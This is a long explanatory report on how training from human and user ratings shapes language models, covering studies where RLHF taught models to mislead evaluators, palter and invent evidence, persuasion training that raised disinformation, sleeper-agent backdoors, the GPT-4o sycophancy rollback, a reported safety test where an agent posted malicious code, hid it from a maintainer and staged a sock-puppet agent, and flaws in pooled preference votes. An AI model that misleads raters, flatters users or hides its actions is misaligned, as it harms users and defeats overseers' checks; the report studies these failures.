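Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their work. They describe, but did not measure, a second source of over-optimisation, in which raters choose answers that only appear to be what they want. No amount of extra data would remove this bias, because it is systematic.

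### Wen and colleagues' experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that second source with real people. They trained models on two tasks with known right answers, using rewards that imitated human judgement, and asked people to judge the models' work before and after training.

The question-answering task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model received a passage, a question and two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. Several people working without a time limit had established the right answer. The programming task came from APPS, a set of hard problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

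The researchers compared three training rewards:

- For question answering, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments. These people had no time limit.
- A general reward model, also for question answering, learned from 38,716 Arena votes.
- For programming, a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers used this as a substitute for human approval. It matched evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as another evaluator did (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63 between evaluators).

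People then judged 250 questions per task without knowing which model had produced the output. For question answering, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. For programming, they hired 10 students with Python experience and gave them ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had already removed candidates who did badly in training, including some who agreed with the model blindly.

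The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rate didn't increase because the model got different questions wrong.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
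| Question answering, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the Arena reward. Evaluators judging the model trained with the task-specific reward were wrong more than half the time.

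The false positive rate corresponds to (1 − d)s in the model above, although these evaluators judged one output at a time. If s stayed at 0.8, the task-specific figures would mean d fell from 0.49 to 0.19. The experiment can't separate a fall in d from a rise in s, but the evaluators' comments suggest that errors became harder to find. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and the invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics.

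The programs changed in a similar way. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied on running tests. In one case the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's programs often failed at the first attempt in such cases. Training did not use the evaluators' tests, but the two simplest tests, which it did use, were evidently similar enough.

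Reduced effort by evaluators doesn't explain the results. On question answering, they used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71–90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people didn't drive the averages.

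Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which they gave only for the right choice or for a program that passed all its tests. They had people judge 160 of the original questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. This is the best evidence that the original reward caused the problem, because the same models and training method improved when the reward measured correctness. In question answering, however, the reward did not depend on the models' arguments, which became unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

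### Misleading people without a reason to deceive

Wen and colleagues used ordinary rewards and standard training, and their models became misleading without being asked to deceive, because misleading behaviour scored well. Other researchers have produced misleading models on purpose, by telling a model to fool people, training it on examples of bad behaviour or designing a reward with an obvious loophole. In *Sleeper Agents*, for example, researchers trained a model to write flawed code whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt.

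This distinction affects how well a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can detect flawed programs. In earlier work, a probe picked out the sleeper agent's flawed programs with a score of 99.3% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. When Wen and colleagues used a similar probe on their own programming model, it did little better than guessing.

One possible reason is that a model trained to deceive has to distinguish when to deceive from when not to, which leaves a signal that a probe can find. A small model that fails at a hard programming problem may contain no signal that its program is wrong. If so, its behaviour is closer to sincere persuasion than to lying, and detecting lies is the wrong test for a method meant to prevent that behaviour.

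### When the model has the facts

In the next experiment, the model had the relevant facts, so ignorance can't explain its false claims. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard for its truth. The researchers studied an assistant in a simulated shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only prices. The assistant could see a table of features, which sometimes left out the one the customer wanted. The researchers compared what the assistant said about the cheapest product before and after RLHF for customer satisfaction.

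| Information given to the assistant | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8b. Satisfaction rose too, with more than 80% of responses receiving the top rating after training.

To find out whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the same facts and used the probability it gave each option as a measure of its belief. They then calculated

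Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 when claims match beliefs exactly and 1 when the two are unrelated. A habitual liar would also score near 0, because the claims would consistently reverse the beliefs. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the model could still distinguish true statements from false ones, but that this distinction had less influence on what it claimed.

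The most damaging behavior was paltering, or misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before RLHF, paltering and unsupported claims harmed customers' decisions about equally. After RLHF, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. A rater who checked each sentence for accuracy would miss paltering, because each one is true.

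The shop is close to the worst case for raters. Customers can see only prices, so they have almost no chance of catching a false claim, and d is near zero by design. The training also rewarded satisfaction at the time of the conversation. Customers would presumably be less satisfied if they rated the assistant after unpacking the product. On two broader sets of questions, the same four kinds of misleading language increased by about 4–10%, compared with 27–58% in the shop.

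### Training for persuasion itself

Approval and persuasion are different goals, but experiments that explicitly reward persuasion show what happens when a reward does not depend on truth. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters each to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. They instructed the models to remain truthful.

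Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. The most striking increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose by 188.6% after one kind of training, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was Llama, whose posts won more often after training even though disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, which shows that approval can rise without more disinformation.

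The audience was artificial, but real people partly confirmed the gains. They compared pairs of Llama's product descriptions and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This confirms that the training made the pitches more attractive to people, but not that the misrepresentations were the reason.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence about the cause, from three studies in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with language models and reported their views before and after. In one test, the system chose from at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a reward model predicted would shift the person's opinion most. With open models, this made conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

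The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Methods that led a model to make more claims tended to make its claims less accurate. However, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points, with no clear gain in persuasion.

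A reward for persuasion can encourage false claims without favouring falsehood itself. For example, if it favours answers that make many factual claims, a model can produce such answers more easily when some of the claims are wrong. This fits Arena voters' preference for long answers.

A listener who is harder to persuade does not necessarily protect against this. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for changing a listener's belief. The model trained with a stubborn listener went from about one invented claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps, and it used false information more often than a model trained with a neutral listener. A sceptical listener who cannot check the facts may just lead a model to invent more evidence.

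### Christiano's warning

Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, and Geoffrey Hinton argued that RLHF gives a model an incentive to score highly and does not teach it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano described a UK AI Security Institute safety test in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. The agent then tried to hide what it had done from the software's maintainer, and set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request.

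That agent was trying to complete a task, and nothing in the account traces its behaviour to preference ratings. The case is still relevant because the model tried to influence a particular person's judgement. Gao and colleagues assumed in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and cautioned that their formulas might fail for models that could. Christiano thinks such models are no longer a distant prospect. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and reports that they already adjust to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. A model that can do this would not need thousands of votes to learn which errors a rater tends to miss.

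According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects fixing faulty rewards and building better graders to work for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

### How far the argument reaches

Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes for the question-answering task, but the passage alone takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training, so this part of the experiment shows how people judge answers when they can't check the source. The programming result is more convincing because evaluators had ten minutes, which was enough to write and run several tests, and the false positive rate still rose by 18 points.

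More time would probably have reduced the false positives, but it would not have changed the finding on correctness, because the researchers measured correctness without using the evaluators' verdicts. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and correctness still barely improved. Three minutes is also more time than many real raters spend. Wen and colleagues estimate that an anonymous user typically takes about one minute per rating.

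Some evidence suggests that people judge answers better when they find out they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback while working with an assistant. When the assistant was usually wrong, the share of disagreements in which participants switched to its answer fell from 56% to 35% by the fourth round. When it was usually right, that share rose from 80% to 95%, which would make its occasional mistakes harder to catch. Preference raters seldom get such feedback, because most of their questions have no recorded answer.

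*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people accepted more answers as correct when a model explained them, including many wrong ones. This happened less when people saw an answer's weaknesses as well as its strengths. AI help for raters could therefore raise d, but one-sided arguments could lower it.

The models that Wen, Liang, and El and Zou trained had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is a fair reason to doubt the numbers. The best models of 2026 are far larger and get many more questions right. A stronger model has less need to bluff on questions like those in QuALITY, but people also give stronger models harder work, in which raters have more trouble finding errors. Size alone doesn't explain why correctness barely improved, since training on the true reward improved it in models of the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried their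 reward model on leading models of the time, including GPT-4.5, and found a smaller gain in persuasion, about 0.6 points.

Accuracy can also improve with RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text. GPT-3 had received no instruction tuning, so preference ratings may account for only part of the difference. Still, the error-detection model would predict this result. A rater who has the text can catch most inventions, and when d is high, the easiest way to win approval is to be accurate.

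Automatic checks can raise d much further. If a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, a wrong answer gets no reward, however well it reads. Automatic checks can also reward declining to answer over answering wrongly, which raters who dislike refusals often fail to do. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a reward of 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Under a simpler scheme that gives −1 to both, a model scores no better by saying it doesn't know than by answering wrongly.

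But an automatic check catches only the errors it tests for. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward was automatic, and the model learned to pass two easy tests while failing others. Requiring the model to pass every test, an average of 34 per problem, largely solved this. Real software rarely comes with a complete set of tests, and checking the final answer to a mathematical problem doesn't show whether the explanation is sound. In question answering, rewarding the model only for choosing the right answer left it with arguments that people found unconvincing.

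People usually can't test open-ended advice before they rate it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job, or how to handle a quarrel with a sister, has no known solution to compare with the reply. The consequences may take months to appear, and even then the person won't know how the alternative would have turned out. But they rate the answer within a minute or two of reading it, when a confident and sympathetic reply has its greatest advantage over a correct one.

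## Training on users' thumbs, hearts and side-by-side choices

A company with a popular chatbot can collect ratings without recruiting raters, by logging how users react to its answers. Like Anthropic's crowdworkers, these users rate answers to their own prompts, so they know what they wanted but are open to flattery.

### From a click to a reward

People can chat with Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried five user signals from these chats: another message within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and a written comment about the answer.

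When ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better, the result looks just like a crowdworker's vote, so a developer can use the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. A heart or thumb belongs to one answer, with no rejected answer beside it. Developers instead train a classifier, a model that reads the conversation and the answer and predicts whether the reaction will follow. If its output is u, training minimises

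loss = −s · log σ(u) − (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u))

where s is 1 if the user left the reaction and 0 otherwise. The predicted probability, σ(u), then serves as the reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained on single labelled answers instead of pairs. They took Anthropic's helpfulness data, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the crowdworker had chosen it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than an ordinary reward model, and the gap shrank as the data grew.

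Real reactions are much worse data than this. Anthropic's workers had compared two answers before choosing, and every answer in the test had a label. To leave a heart in Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, a user has to hold a finger on a message and pick the emoji, and only about 0.1% of messages get one. Hearts are most common in personal writing, recommendations and chats where people bond with the AI, and they often come at the end of a conversation. All other messages count as 0, whether the user disliked the answer or liked it and closed the app.

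### Why companies want user signals

Han and colleagues at Meta argue that hired annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' priorities. A user who has a real resignation letter to send will probably notice if the draft is too angry for their boss. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the code runs. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

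The signals are also cheap and plentiful, even at 0.1%, and they keep up with changes in what people use the product for.

Finally, users' reactions are related to whether they come back. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how much they used the assistant that first day. Users whose rate of heart reactions was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a product probably leave more hearts and come back more often. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their reward partly because of this result.

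### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues trained the classifier on a million examples, each containing an answer and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They oversampled hearts so that they made up 10% of the examples. At the normal rate, it would take about 100 million messages to collect those 100,000 hearts.

The classifier scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy could come from recognising friendly conversations rather than good answers. A second test, on ten versions of the assistant, is more convincing. The researchers calculated each version's average score on the same 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, and none had been trained to get hearts, but a company could reasonably use such a score to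 spot a release that users will like less.

The researchers then used the score as a reward. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both judged by reward models based on annotators' ratings. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They assigned users at random to one of the three versions.

| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
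|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each model answered at least a million prompts, but users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of responses, which comes to about 1,000 hearts for the first model, 1,100 for the second and 1,280 for the third. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to almost 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent and one user can leave many hearts. The larger gain is much too big to be due to chance.

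Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score don't mean much, because only the gaps between scores matter. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 mean that annotators would prefer the original model's answers about 52% and 56% of the time, so the losses are modest. The changes in the answers don't support the argument that users know better than annotators what helps them. The models became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

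The model with the highest weight on hearts also began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" One user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, probably because satisfied users say thank you, the assistant says goodbye, and they leave a heart on that last message. Saying goodbye doesn't make the user satisfied, but the classifier rewards it anyway. This over-optimisation happened even though two other rewards worked against it. The researchers suggest counting hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score.

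The classifier was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it marked down justified refusals because users seldom leave a heart when the assistant turns them down. Filtering the training data for unsafe examples barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

The link between hearts and returning users looks weaker after this experiment. A 28% rise on a base of 0.1% is only 0.028 percentage points. If hearts caused people to return at the rate the researchers measured, that rise would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

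### Why another Meta team only ranked answers

Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters between early 2024 and April 2025. Their goal was engagement, and most of the reward came from trained annotators' judgments of which answers were more engaging. The team decided that predicted thumbs-up and predicted replies were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, even though both broadly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better.

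One reason was delayed feedback. When the model asks a clarifying question, the user answers it and gives a thumbs-up only to the final result. The classifier therefore learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question had made the final answer good. Another reason was that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem, and it is also very similar to what happened with hearts.

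The other two biases came from the conversation around the answer. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varied widely between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict thumbs fairly well by recognising the task. The classifier also put too much weight on how happy the user had seemed in earlier turns. A bonus that depends only on the task or the user's mood cancels out when the model compares several answers to the same message. But it can make a classifier look accurate when it has learned very little about which answer is better.

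Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect the model directly. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so using emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of the conversations in its prompts.

Version 12 was an example of optimizing a reward too hard. The reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, when 50–65% was normal for successful versions, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. In a week-long test with real users, the share of days on which people used the characters hardly changed (+0.05%), and the amount of use among those who used them fell by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised the same two measures by 4.5% and 18.2%.

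Afterwards, the team treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. Annotators' preferences were the main part of the reward, so version 12 is evidence about over-optimisation in general more than about thumbs. Nie and colleagues nevertheless cite it, along with the four biases, as a reason for how they now use thumbs. The model writes several answers to a real user's message, and predicted reactions help rank them. The best answer becomes a training example if its score is high enough.

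Ranking limits the damage because it can only pick from answers the model already gives, but it isn't safe by itself. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four answers at each step, and after about 10,000 steps their model kept saying goodbye. The weight given to the signal and the number of rounds probably matter more than whether the method is called ranking or reinforcement learning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

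OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025. Within three days the company had decided that the updated model was too sycophantic. OpenAI's fairly detailed account of what went wrong makes this the best-documented failure of its kind in a major product.

The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to how OpenAI used feedback. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

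A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose that flattery costs an answer one point on the main reward and earns it two points on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, flattery changes the total by

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Flattery loses 0.4 points at a weight of 0.2 and 0.1 points at 0.3. At 0.4 it gains 0.2 points, so training starts to encourage it. Starting from 0.2, two changes that each add 0.1 to the weight could therefore pass separate tests but together produce a model that flatters users.

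Before the release, OpenAI's usual tests of mathematics, coding and chat mostly looked good, and a small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. The company had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' doubts, and it released the update.

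The A/B test was a poor check on this change. It measured thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward was also based on thumbs. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will do well in a test that counts them. The testers' unease was the only warning that didn't depend on users' approval, and it was too vague to outweigh the favourable test results.

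OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said the updated model had flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

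In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early, and block a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and arranged no independent check, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had made the fixes.

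The episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it already used thumbs to shape its models, so the update only increased their influence.

### Millions of side-by-side choices a day

OpenAI also used user signals other than thumbs for GPT-4o. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported on a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The printed version, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), says that relying on users' feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A longer version, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (reposted on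 a blog by Low, 2025), describes the method.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT was showing millions of times a day. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". People who had worked on the model told the reporters that early versions trained heavily this way had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but had done far better than expected on Arena. The number of daily ChatGPT users also rose, by what one of these people called a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates.

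These are recollections from unnamed people, and the size of the increase is not public. GPT-4o could also handle speech and images, which may have brought in some of the new users. Still, the pattern fits Meta's results, in which training on users' reactions made a model more popular without making it more helpful.

Side-by-side choices avoid several of the problems that Nie and colleagues found with thumbs. Both answers respond to the same message, so the task, the user's mood and the point in the conversation are the same for each. Users who always leave hearts can't distort the result, because they have to pick one answer over the other. But side-by-side choices still reward flattery if people prefer the more flattering answer, and collecting millions of choices a day doesn't correct for that.

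OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and safety checks, and that it had changed its training to stop these signals from becoming too powerful. Families have sued the company over suicides and delusions they blame on GPT-4o. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how far AI causes such illness.

Even so, many users wanted GPT-4o back when OpenAI replaced it with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, and their complaints about the new model's colder tone led Altman to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to retire it on February 13, 2026, and that about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. One of them wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. These users were a small minority, but their preference was lasting and can't be put down to careless clicking.

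### Whether people prefer flattery in experiments

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, reports the largest experiments on this question. In them, 1,605 people were asked to imagine being in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A further 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In each case, some people got an AI that took their side and others got one that didn't.

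People rated the answers that took their side 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the chatbot that sided with them 8–9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the imagined disputes, half of those who had read a supportive answer apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person, compared with three quarters of those who had not.

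The live experiment's design may exaggerate the preference for flattery. In their preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and "morally unacceptable". The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so the second chatbot sometimes condemned people who had done little wrong, and they had good reason to rate it lower. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, partly because people often took neutral answers as support.

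A later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did include a neutral chatbot. Its 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A reward model trained on such choices would not distinguish feeling understood from getting good advice.

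People don't always want more flattery, however. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three altered to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot had the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective one scored 3.76 and 3.73. Users disliked having their views challenged, but adding flattery to the ordinary chatbot didn't raise its ratings. It may already have been agreeable enough, since Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models supported people's actions 49% more often than other people did. Conversations were about the same length with all four chatbots, so a company that only logged whether users kept chatting would have missed the difference in satisfaction.

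Flattery can also backfire when people notice it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious and more if they found it excited. Their trust had almost no relation to whether they thought it agreed with them uncritically. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some said its praise had become worthless because it would praise anything, while others valued the support.

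Many people don't notice sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices two chatbots to help them solve problems, one more sycophantic than the other. Most couldn't tell the difference, and they rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability. Thumbs-down ratings from annoyed users may therefore discourage gushing praise, but they won't do much to stop a chatbot from quietly accepting a user's wrong diagnosis of a problem.

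Training on long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised to do, is an obvious response to these problems, but it is difficult. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict than hearts. A user may return next week because of any of dozens of answers, or because they have an essay due. Returning is also weak evidence that the earlier advice was good. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, participants who talked to the supportive chatbot were less willing to repair the relationship they had come to discuss, and more willing to use the same chatbot again.

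## What popularity measures and what it leaves out

Even if every rater reads answers A and B carefully, catches the errors and votes sincerely, a majority for A shows only that more voters prefer A to B. It does not show how strongly they prefer it, how much worse A is for those who preferred B, or what people who never voted would have chosen.

### A majority that lowers total welfare

Suppose 100 people compare two answers, A and B. Sixty would each gain one unit of benefit from getting A instead of B, and 40 would each lose five. If everyone votes for the answer that is better for them, A wins by 60 to 40. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these votes gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's, so training pushes the language model towards A. But if everyone gets A instead of B, the 60 gain 60 units and the 40 lose 200, so total welfare falls by 140 units.

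*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a case in which a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' votes. Most of the customers are well off and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The reward model therefore learns to mark down answers that mention the grants, and the few customers who need one never find out how they could afford to study.

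In this example, a student's income affects their vote but isn't part of the reward model's input. If students mentioned their income in the prompt, the reward model could learn to score the same information differently for different students.

Counting each person's vote equally avoids having to measure benefit in units that mean the same for everyone, which arguably nobody can do. It also avoids rewarding people who exaggerate, as a system that gave more weight to stronger feelings would. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the Pell Grant example doesn't need precise units, since losing a chance to go to college is clearly worse than skimming an irrelevant paragraph.

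### Pooled votes as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled votes from people who disagree ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of votes that an answer would win against the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score, so real training only approximates this ranking.

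Suppose the 100 people above also consider a third answer, C. The 60 rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 people still prefer A to B. This protects the 40 who would lose the most, but only because of how people rank C. If the 60 ranked C above B, the averages would be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A would again get the highest reward.

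The 60 could therefore get the result they want by pretending to prefer C to B. A crowdworker who rates answers for strangers has little reason to do this, but a company or political group with a stake in the model's answers might do it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when people's differences from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. Recipes might come close to meeting this condition, if tastes vary about as much for one dish as for another. Advice about Pell Grants doesn't, because it is almost worthless to most people and very valuable to a few. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

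Pooled votes can also conflict because raters had different instructions. The researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness ratings, its harmlessness ratings, or both, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. The researchers then trained a model on both sets of ratings to predict a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range, which penalises an answer that does badly by either standard. This cut the combined model's rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, but lowered accuracy at predicting helpfulness ratings from 68.2% to 66.2%.

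### How far pooled training can fall short

The 60–40 example assumed that people always vote for the answer they prefer, even if they hardly care. In practice, people often choose less consistently when the difference matters less to them, so their votes partly reflect how much they care. Suppose someone who would gain u units from A votes for it with probability σ(u). The 60 then vote for A 73% of the time and the 40 almost never do, so A loses with 44% of the votes.

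If the same people were three times as decisive, choosing with probability σ(3u), A would win with 57% of the vote. Votes can therefore reflect total welfare less well when raters act on every slight preference than when they choose almost at random if their preference is slight.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this kind of voter to calculate how much welfare a training method can lose. They scored each person's benefit from an answer from 0 to 1 and assumed that a person votes for answer x over answer y with probability σ(k × (benefit of x − benefit of y)). A higher k makes people more likely to vote for the answer that benefits them more. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit that any permitted model could achieve to the average benefit from the model that the method produces.

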